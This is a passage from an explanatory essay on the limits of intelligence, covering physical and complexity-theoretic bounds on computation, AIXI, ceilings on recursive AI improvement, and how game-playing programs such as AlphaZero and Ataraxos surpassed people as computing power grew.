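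The rows use different units, but the gaps between them are so large that this hardly matters. A data centre of this kind would already do a million times as many operations as a brain at Carlsmith's central estimate, and Landauer's limit would let it do millions of times more. Machines have limits, as premise 3 allows, but those limits are far above the brain's level.

These limits are still finite. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same link between energy and speed to the whole universe. The visible part contains the equivalent of roughly 10^53 kilograms and has existed for 4 × 10^17 seconds. Lloyd concluded in 2002 that it could have performed about 10^120 operations in that time. There are more than 10^120 orders in which a delivery driver could visit 81 addresses.

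### Is the brain near its own limit?

Researchers disagree about how efficient the brain is. In 1998, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, which suggests a lot of waste. But Laughlin also told Scientific American that neurons in the cortex have fibres "pretty close to the physical limit".

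Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a physical limit on how thin nerve fibres can usefully be. Neurons produce spikes by opening tiny valves, called ion channels, that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat alone can flip a channel open. A stiffer channel would resist this but take more energy to switch, so neurons use many loose channels, and one accidental opening usually has little effect. Thinner fibres have room for fewer channels. In fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, one accidental opening can set off a spike. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

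The brain thus seems to be close to the best that ion channels allow but far from the best that physics allows. People who call it efficient can add that most of its energy, about 80 per cent in the cortex, goes on carrying signals, a necessary part of the job that Landauer's limit leaves out. That is a fair defence of evolution's design, but it doesn't help the case against machines, because machines don't have to use ion channels. To claim that the brain is efficient at thinking, we would also need to know the fewest operations that its tasks require, and we can't learn that by counting the operations it performs.

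Making the brain larger would help less than one might expect. In most mammals the neurons grow along with the brain, so they lie farther apart and signals take longer to travel between them. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40 per cent. If the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain grew fast enough to keep up, it would push them apart. Primates partly avoid this problem because their neurons stayed small. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. But a human brain already uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and 65 per cent in newborns. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns.

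Computers also have delays, such as those between chips, but their signals travel much faster. A fast nerve signal, at 100 metres a second, takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A signal can therefore cross a machine the size of a large building in less time than a nerve signal takes to cross a brain.

### What the extra operations are worth

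Capacity explains why machines far outperform people at some tasks. For example, no one can multiply as fast as a calculator or memorise as much text as a language model. Capacity explains much less about general ability. A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, but Scientific American reports that the cow isn't any smarter. On Carlsmith's central estimate, an H100 GPU has the processing power of a human brain, but it does nothing useful without the right program.

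Finding that program also depends, at least partly, on computation. An image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses 10^10 operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. Producing a mind could therefore require a far more powerful computer than running one.

Better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs. The threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues cite comes mostly from many small improvements. Over ten years it compounds to a factor of 59,000, nearly six times the ratio between the top and bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. A machine operation therefore accomplished more in 2022 than in 2012, and nobody knows how much an operation in the brain accomplishes by comparison.

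The supply of data also matters, but whether a person learns from far less data than a language model or far more depends on where one measures the person's intake. A model's training text, at a trillion words, comes to about 6,000 gigabytes. By the age of 20 a person has been awake for about 4 × 10^8 seconds. At 10 bits a second she has taken in half a gigabyte, but the colour-sensitive cells of one eye have put out more than 80 million gigabytes. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, so the useful amount lies somewhere between those two figures.

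## What no finite system can compute, however large

A large data centre may do a million times as many operations a second as a brain, but on some problems that advantage helps very little. The best known method guaranteed to find the delivery driver's shortest round takes roughly 2^n steps for n addresses. This is far quicker than comparing every possible order, but each extra address still doubles the work. A million is about 2^20, so in the same time the data centre can handle only about 20 more addresses than a computer with the speed of one brain.

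### Finding a route and checking one

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some program always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle an input about 30 times as long if the work grows as n², but only about ten items longer if it grows as 2^n.

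The class NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. One example is whether the driver can visit every address and return to the start in less than 100 kilometres. Anyone who finds such a route can prove the answer is yes by adding up the distances, but no single route can prove the answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. If they are, then whenever a yes is easy to check, it is also easy to find. The driver's problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases of it would yield a fast method for everything in NP.

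Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference between finding a good answer and proving it is the best with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01% of the shortest possible length. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, but a haulage firm could have used the route as soon as Helsgaun found it.

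Intractability usually concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, so good approximate answers may still be possible. But once an answer is near-optimal, even a cleverer competitor can improve it only slightly. After June 2003, for example, no intelligence could have shortened the Swedish route by more than 69 units. Researchers had measured how much improvement remained in this case, which is rarely possible.

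Checking that a move in a game is best is harder than checking the length of a route. To prove that a chess move wins, a player needs an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, and there is no obvious way to make such a proof short. Chess on its ordinary board has a fixed number of positions, so perfect play would be trivial with unlimited computation, as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. But a real machine can't simply store the answers. Even one bit for each of the 10^47 positions would exceed what physics allows in an object with the size and mass of a brain.

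### Limits that nobody has proved

The halting problem has been proven uncomputable, but most claims that a problem is intractable are conjectures. Proving one means ruling out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, and it is easy to get wrong. When a journal published a supposed proof that P and NP differ, Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for one problem.

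In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". There are 2^n possible settings. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, ten more switches would double this minimum.

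The two companies' algorithms would beat every bound of this form. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he has not verified the proof but thinks it is safe to assume the hypothesis is false. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review, as is Ryan Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis.

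The improvement is tiny at any practical size. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of switches. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, the exponent for 65,536 switches is exactly n, no better than trying every setting. It falls to half of n only at about 10^77 switches. Fortnow explains that the algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for the delivery driver's problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people", in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

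If the proof holds up, AI systems have removed a limit that hundreds of studies had taken for granted, so today's list of intractable problems is a poor guide to what will be intractable for future machines. The following month, both companies claimed to have found a new limit, this time on computing certain large algebraic expressions. One such expression is formed by giving each road a different symbol, multiplying the symbols along every possible round, and adding the products. The driver needs only one good round, not this sum, so the result leaves open whether P and NP are the same.

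### A part that has to model the whole

A machine that models the world is also part of it, which creates a limit that no algorithm can remove. Suppose the machine's memory holds n bits and the rest of the world holds m bits. Together they have 2^(n+m) possible states, but the memory has only 2^n. On average, each memory state corresponds to 2^m states of the world, which the machine can't tell apart. Extra memory doesn't help, because each new bit is also part of the world the machine has to model.

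The counting shows that a machine can't have a separate record for every state its world might be in, but it could still have a complete description of one particular world if that world is compressible. A librarian can describe a million copies of the same book by keeping one copy and writing down the number. Programs can even contain descriptions of themselves. So Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect, could in principle carry a full description of it if it were regular enough. She still couldn't read off her own future from it. If she does the opposite of whatever she is forecast to do, any forecast she reads before acting will be wrong.

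Demski and Garrabrant mainly discuss how this affects the theory of learning. In the standard Bayesian account, a learner starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those her observations contradict. Many of the theory's guarantees assume that the true world is in the collection. Emmy can't store even one fully accurate description of a complicated world, so with enough observations she would rule out everything she started with. She therefore has to keep using descriptions she knows are wrong in places, and researchers have no complete theory of how to do this well. A larger machine would have better approximations, but it would need such a theory too.

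### Sequences that defeat their predictor

The trick of doing the opposite also limits prediction more generally. For any program p that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit, we can construct a sequence on which p gets every digit wrong, however many digits it has read. We run p on the digits so far, write down the opposite of its prediction, and repeat.

The program that produces the sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, which take up some small number of bits c. The sequence's algorithmic complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p itself. A predictor that can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to n has to avoid being defeated in this way, so

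K(p) > n − c.

In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

This partly supports the argument from a complex world, since a machine that can hold a more complex predictor can learn sequences that no simpler predictor can. But more hardware doesn't automatically make a predictor more complex. A short learning program is still short on a faster chip with a larger empty memory, and it still fails to predict the sequence constructed to make it fail. Raising the limit requires adding information, for example by training the program on other data first.

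The construction also shows that every predictor, however large, fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself. This matters little for predicting stars or proteins, whose behavior doesn't depend on the forecast, but it matters more against an opponent who can run a copy of the predictor. A trading firm whose program leaked, for example, could lose to a rival with only slightly more computing power.

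Limits of the kind Gödel discovered apply to proving that a predictor is powerful. Suppose a formal system F, which proves only true statements, could prove that some particular string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could then search through F's proofs until it found such a proof, and print the string. That program needs only F's rules, the number one billion and a few instructions for searching, so it is much shorter than a billion bits unless F's rules are enormously long. But the proof says that no program so short can print the string, so F can't contain such a proof unless its rules are that long.

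A proof that p learns every sequence up to complexity n would also prove, by the inequality above, that p's own complexity is more than n − c. Once n is large enough, F can't prove this about any predictor. Engineers could still build such a predictor and find that it worked, but they couldn't use F to prove in advance that it would learn every sequence up to complexity n.

Proofs cause a stranger problem for an agent that reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows its own program and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 note pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". An agent that found a proof of this would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be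 true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, which generalises Gödel's second theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

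An agent with less time to search would have missed the proof and taken the $10, so extra computation leads to a worse decision here. The example is artificial, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that it depends on $10 being the default. But they think the underlying problem of how an agent should reason about choices it can prove it won't make is unsolved. People manage to take the $10, so the problem probably has a solution, but more hardware alone won't provide one.

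### Processes without a shortcut

Dividing 10,000 by seven leaves a remainder of four, so 10,000 days after a Monday it will be a Friday. This is much quicker than counting through the days. There is usually no such shortcut for the Game of Life. Its rules fit in a few lines, but finding out what a complicated pattern will look like after 10,000 steps generally requires running the steps. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

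A version of the contrarian program shows that shortcuts can't always exist. Suppose some method could predict the output of every program in less time than the program takes to run. Someone could then write a program that applies the method to its own code, waits for the prediction and outputs something else. So no method can always be both faster and right. The proof doesn't identify which natural processes lack a shortcut. Wolfram thinks irreducibility is everywhere in nature, but it would be very hard to prove for a particular cell or economy.

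Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that science consists of finding more of them. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions of concepts. Artificial neural networks already form millions of internal groupings, most of which have no name in any language. He leaves open whether these groupings are useful outside the network that formed them.

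Wolfram's most concrete example is the quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors. People can learn to control a helicopter, but they never managed a quadcopter until digital controllers took over most of the work. Wolfram thinks a quadcopter has too many things to adjust at once for a brain like ours, and he expects that a bigger brain could do more. But the controller is a cheap chip with far less computing power than a brain, so the example is better evidence that speed and suitable design matter than that size does.

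Wolfram concludes that a bigger brain would track more details, form higher abstractions and model the world more precisely, but that irreducibility would eventually limit it too. He doesn't expect those abstractions to be very alien, because in his experience most higher abstractions use familiar patterns of reasoning once one understands them. His view is more hopeful than Wolpert's, but it rests on the abstractions that one human mathematician has managed to understand.

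Irreducibility limits both brains and machines, but it limits brains much more. Computers can often run all the steps of a process, as Wolfram notes, but brains can't, so people rely heavily on abstraction. A process with no shortcut may still run much faster on a chip than it does in nature. In that case, a computer can predict the outcome before it happens, which a person couldn't do unaided.

Memory can also replace some of the steps. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that getting a result with less work may require a much longer description that contains the products of earlier work. Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life, stores each block of cells it encounters along with the later state of the block's centre, and skips ahead whenever the same block recurs. Chess programs similarly use tables of solved endgames. A machine with a large memory can build up many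 such results and copy them to other machines. The method helps only when situations recur, so it does little for a process that keeps producing new ones.

### The best possible agent

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gives a theoretical upper bound on what any learner could achieve. It maximises a score that he and Shane Legg proposed as a measure of intelligence. For an agent π, the score is

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

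where the sum runs over every computable world μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that world, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in it. A world whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much.

At each step, AIXI keeps only the programs that would have produced its observations so far, given its own actions. It works out the expected reward of every possible plan and takes the first action of the plan with the highest. It explores without a separate instruction to do so, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever what it would learn is likely to increase its later reward. AIXI is uncomputable because some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and the halting problem means no algorithm can identify them all.

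Hutter's computable version considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps. Its computation time is of the order t × 2^l, so doubling the computing power allows programs to be one bit longer. The 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimated for the whole visible universe would cover programs of up to 398 bits, or about 50 characters of text. Genewein and colleagues describe more sophisticated approximations and suggest that training a large network to predict internet text is a crude one. They consider the theoretical case for reaching superintelligence with current methods neither complete nor conclusive.

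AIXI is optimal only on average, and the weights in that average depend on which computer the programs are written for. An interpreter lets one computer run programs written for another, so program lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. But if the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the weight of a given world can change by a factor of up to 2^1000. AIXI also takes its reward as given. Hutter remarks that even unlimited computation wouldn't make driving a car trivial, because it is hard even to define good driving precisely.

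AIXI also doesn't belong to any world it considers, because all those worlds are computable and AIXI is not. It therefore can't represent itself, or another agent like it, as part of its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant use it as their example of an agent that acts on the world from outside. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem, but AIXI as originally defined is a bound on a kind of agent that nobody could build.

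Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't show an engineer how to build a modern engine. But she can use thermodynamics to calculate the limit on an engine's efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work, and she can measure how close her own engine comes. No such comparison is possible with AIXI because the score depends on K, which is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate exactly what AIXI, a person or a real machine would score. People may be far below the bound, but most of that gap could be impossible for any machine to close.

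### Where a machine might stop

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. Physics, intractability and logic account for three. The other three arise when a machine has to deal with the world outside it:

- Experiments take time. If a machine can't simulate an organism or a society precisely enough, it has to wait and see what happens.
- Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite space and energy, and building the others takes time and materials.
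- Measurements are imprecise and knowledge is incomplete, which limits both prediction and control.

They caution that such limits rarely determine whether a particular achievement is possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. We can't deduce from a theorem about computation whether a drug can stop cells from ageing. That depends on biology, and on how much of it someone could learn from existing data instead of decades of trials.

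A machine may also stop improving well before it reaches any of these limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers an AI that helps to build a better AI, which then builds a better one still. People often assume that such a process would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Even there, he points out, the result could lose a game that was unbalanced against it and might fail to predict other agents. He lists five other ceilings that it could reach first:

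- the resources available, since our solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it is slow;
- the type of hardware, since even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows;
- the type of algorithm, since even an optimal neural network may make poor use of its computing power;
- the training data, which lack a good deal of what people know but can't put into words;
- some weakness in the AI that started the process.

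Two such processes could therefore end at quite different levels. Most of these limits depend on the machine's design, and a different design might raise them, but nobody knows how far above human ability they are. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present systems better than people at everything. Much of these systems' recent progress comes from practice on tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check.

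## How game programs surpassed people, and by how much

The rules of a board game determine who wins, so a program can practise without a teacher and researchers can count its wins. This makes games the best way to measure how far machines have surpassed people. Games are also a fair test of premise 4, because programs have played chess on computers of very different power since the 1950s.

### How large the games are and which are solved

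Draughts, which Americans call checkers, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and chess has about 4.8 × 10^44. John Tromp, a computer scientist, estimated the chess figure in 2021 from a random sample of 2 million positions. For each position, he and his helpers found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can, as he explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*. Plaat uses an older estimate, 10^47, which is about 200 times higher.

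Go players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 possible arrangements. *Sequencing Chess* (2016) puts the legal share at roughly 1 per cent. The Chessprogramming wiki's *John Tromp* page gives the exact number of legal positions, a 171-digit figure from January 2016 equal to about 2.1 × 10^170.

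Game trees are larger still. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published a paper in 1950 on programming a computer to play chess, estimated that there are about 10^120 sensible chess games. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) explains that he assumed about 30 legal moves at each of 80 turns.

Solving a game means working out how it ends if neither side makes a mistake. A strong solution gives the right move in every position, as anyone can do for noughts and crosses. A weak solution gives only the result from the starting position and a way for each side to secure it, so it may not include the right move for a player who has already made a mistake.

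Schaeffer (2007) weakly solved draughts after 18 years of work, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. *Checker is solved* (2007) reports that dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989, and that the game is about a million times more complex than Connect Four, which researchers had solved earlier. The blog post *Checkers (10^20 positions) Solved* (2007) puts the work at about 10^14 calculations, or one for every 5 million positions. The proof could skip so many positions because it needs only one good move at each turn for the side it is defending. It must answer every reply to that move, but it can ignore the positions that the defender's other moves would lead to.

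Other solutions have followed. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) solves a version of chess on a five-by-five board, which has about 9 × 10^18 positions. *Othello is Solved* (2023) shows that Othello is a draw, though this is again only a weak solution. In some positions with 36 of the 64 squares still empty, the program still needs a lot of calculation to find the right move.

*Othello is Solved* suggests that chess might be next, which looks optimistic. If a proof for chess also needed one calculation for every 5 million positions, it would take about 10^38 calculations. A billion computers that each examined 60 million positions a second would need about 50 trillion years. A larger game would probably need fewer calculations per position, but the number would have to be enormously lower for a proof to be practical. The programs that beat people at chess and Go therefore can't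 rely on a proof of the right move, as a draughts program can, and must choose moves in some other way.

### How AlphaZero learns

Earlier chess programs scored positions with rules that grandmasters had helped to write, about the value of each piece, the safety of the king and so on. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules of the game and learned the rest by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

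AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, a guess about which moves are worth examining. The other is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. Before training, the network's internal numbers are random, so both outputs are useless.

The program uses these outputs to guide a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. It runs the network on that position and adds the resulting value to the running average for every move along the line. Then it goes back to the start and follows another line. At each turn it favours moves with a high average so far, a high probability and few previous visits. Slightly simplified, it takes the move with the highest

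average value + probability × √N / (1 + n),

where N is the number of lines it has tried from that position and n is the number that began with this move.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 25 lines, the search has tried A 15 times with an average value of 0.1, B eight times with an average of 0.3, and C twice with an average of −0.2. The formula gives A a score of 0.29, B a score of 0.47 and C a score of −0.03, so the next line begins with B. The network gave A the highest probability, but the search is moving towards B because B has the higher average value. Since the program averages many values, a single wrong one does less harm than in minimax, which picks out the extremes.

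When the search ends, the program chooses its move according to how often it tried each one. Say that 20 per cent of the lines began with A, 75 per cent with B and 5 per cent with C. AlphaZero stores these shares, plays on to the end of the game, and stores the result as well. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

In the first term, z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. If it predicted 0.3 and the player won, this term is 0.49. The second term compares the search's shares, π, with the network's probabilities, p, summed over the moves. In the example it is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.69 if the probabilities matched the shares exactly. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's internal numbers and c is a constant. This term keeps those numbers from growing too large.

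The network thus learns to guess immediately what the search took many steps to find. In the next game, the search starts from a better guess and finds even better moves. The results of finished games keep this process from being circular, because the rules, not the network, determine who won.

In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the games and another 64 trained the network. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 3 billion positions. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours, but four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one chip. The same method also learned Go and shogi, or Japanese chess, but each game needed its own network. Plaat notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

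### A tiny fraction of the positions

In a later match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that Stockfish examined about 60 million. In three minutes AlphaZero would get through

60,000 × 180 ≈ 10^7 positions,

which is about 2 × 10^-38 of the 4.8 × 10^44 that exist. Stockfish would cover a thousand times as many, but that is still only 2 × 10^-35 of the total. AlphaZero nevertheless won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the other 839.

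Neither program came anywhere near computing the whole game, so AlphaZero won by approximating it better. This is evidence against the idea that a machine's advantage lies in holding more of the world. AlphaZero and a person both examine a fraction of chess so close to zero that the two fractions hardly differ. Silver and colleagues say that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves for each decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands. The larger search is a real difference, but much of AlphaZero's strength must come from how well it selects moves to examine and evaluates the positions they lead to.

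The comparison with Stockfish can also be misleading because AlphaZero does far more arithmetic on each position. It has to run a large neural network, and it used special chips to do so. Although it searched a thousand times fewer positions, it didn't do a thousand times less computation.

A network can play chess fairly well without search, using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small system of the AlphaZero type. When it played the move its network rated highest, it scored 44 per cent over 100 games against a version of Stockfish limited to 1,000 positions per move. That result puts the network without search at a rating of about 1,660, which would be respectable for a club player.

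### From Deep Blue to poker

Alan Turing wrote a chess program before any computer could run it. The program looked only two moves ahead, but calculating each move by hand took him 15 to 30 minutes. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, trace the later progress of chess programs. In 1957 a program on an IBM mainframe could play a full game. Ten years later another program entered a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

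That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games, but a year later AlphaZero learned without them.

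In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its own moves, so its makers didn't have to supply the rules. History of Data Science notes that it could play both board games and Atari video games. That same year, Pluribus beat professionals at multiplayer poker. This was a new kind of success because poker players can't see each other's cards, though the amount of hidden information is small. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands.

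### What a rating says

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points above another's, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. With a lead of 800, the power of ten is 10^-2, so E = 1/1.01, or 0.99. Over 100 games, a score of 0.99 per game might mean 98 wins and two draws.

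Under the formula, every 400 rating points of lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. If Anna is 400 points above Ben and Ben is 400 above Clara, the two leads add to 800 and their odds multiply, so Anna should score 100 game points for each one that Clara scores.

In July 2021 the chess program Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,547. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, in May 2014. The 665-point gap gives the program an expected score of 0.98. Thompson and colleagues compare Carlsen's chances against Stockfish to those of a top amateur against a grandmaster.

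The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because people earn their ratings by playing people, while programs earn theirs by playing programs. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, explains that only rating differences within a pool are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would therefore predict games between programs equally well. Lining up the two scales requires games between people and programs, but these are now rare, and programs win nearly all of them. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the games are mostly against people up to 2006 and between programs after that.

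Still, Carlsen would lose a 100-game match badly even if the estimated gap were off by 300 points. He could expect about 11 points if the true gap were 300 points smaller, and less than half a point if it were 300 points larger.

Elo ratings also assume that strength is a single scale, so whoever beats the champion will beat everyone the champion beats. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. It can fail in serious games too, such as Go, where some people have beaten top programs with tricks that a professional would easily counter.

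### Games with hidden pieces

Until recently, machines had not mastered the classical board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in poker. The established methods for poker require too much computation when so much information is hidden, and an earlier industrial project had spent millions of dollars on computing without surpassing the best human players.

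*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a program that did surpass human players, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play and has a network that proposes moves and predicts results. A second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. During a game, Ataraxos draws several plausible arrangements from these estimates, plays out its possible moves against each, and shifts towards the moves that do best.

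The program Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses in the program between games, while the program didn't adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for three other games. Their programs beat world champions at Barrage, a short form of Stratego, and beat earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game. They also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own.

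Programs have also overtaken people in other hidden-information games in the same period. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that its program, Obscuro, won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength, and calls it superhuman after a further match with the top player. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play an online war game in seven days on four graphics chips. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

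Under the Elo formula, these results correspond to leads of about 300 points for Ataraxos over Niemeijer, and 180 and 100 for the Generals.io program over its two opponents. These leads are all well below the chess gap, but the machines' advantage in skill may not be smaller. Good Stratego requires taking risks and playing unpredictably, so a weaker player wins more often than she would at chess, and the same lead in skill produces a smaller lead in points. Ratings from different games are therefore a poor guide to where machines are furthest ahead.

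Specialised programs achieved all these victories. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tried a more general approach, using language models to help discover methods of play. In chess, the best of the resulting programs scored around 7 per cent against Stockfish at its weakest setting, and none scored anything against it at a medium setting. These results are little guide to how well a language model plays when it chooses the moves itself, but they show that a general system can't yet be relied on to produce a strong chess program.

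### What ten times the computing power buys

Premise 4, that more capacity yields better decisions, implies that programs should play better on more powerful computers. They do, and the improvement is regular. Thompson and colleagues found that, among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. For Go, the figure was 246. The Deep Blue team had used a similar rule of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

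Jones studied the question in a more controlled way with Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect her two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had the versions for each board play each other. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each version was.

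On every board, strength at first barely rose above random play, then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, and levelled off at perfect play. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, but reaching it on the 9 × 9 board still took less than three hours on one graphics chip. Jones also found that training and search could replace each other. With ten times as much training, a program needed only a fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength.

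In the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Jones mentions a simple model with the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as she has units of computation, and whoever draws the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). Twice the draws give a probability of 2/3, and ten times the draws give odds of 10 to 1, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. The programs perform as if each had a number of strategies proportional to its computation and the better strategy won, though Jones treats the resemblance as only suggestive.

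By this standard, extra computation helps a little more in Hex than in the model and less in chess, where a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by only about four. But the general form is the same, in that multiplying computing power by a given factor brings roughly the same gain in rating each time. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found this form in Connect Four and in Pentago, another board game.

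This is good evidence for premise 4 within games, but large gains take far more computing power. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, a lead of 665 points corresponds to about 560 times the computing power, and the next 665 would need another factor of 560. Machines can keep gaining this way for a while because hardware keeps getting cheaper. At recent rates, a decade brings a 60-fold improvement, which would be worth about 430 points, while a person's brain gains no computing power in the same time.

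The figures for chess probably overstate how much hardware contributed. Thompson and colleagues say that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in the programs' strength, but newer programs had both faster machines and better methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. According to a study they cite, a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that in 1997, so better methods alone must have made programs much stronger.

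### The bitter lesson and brute force

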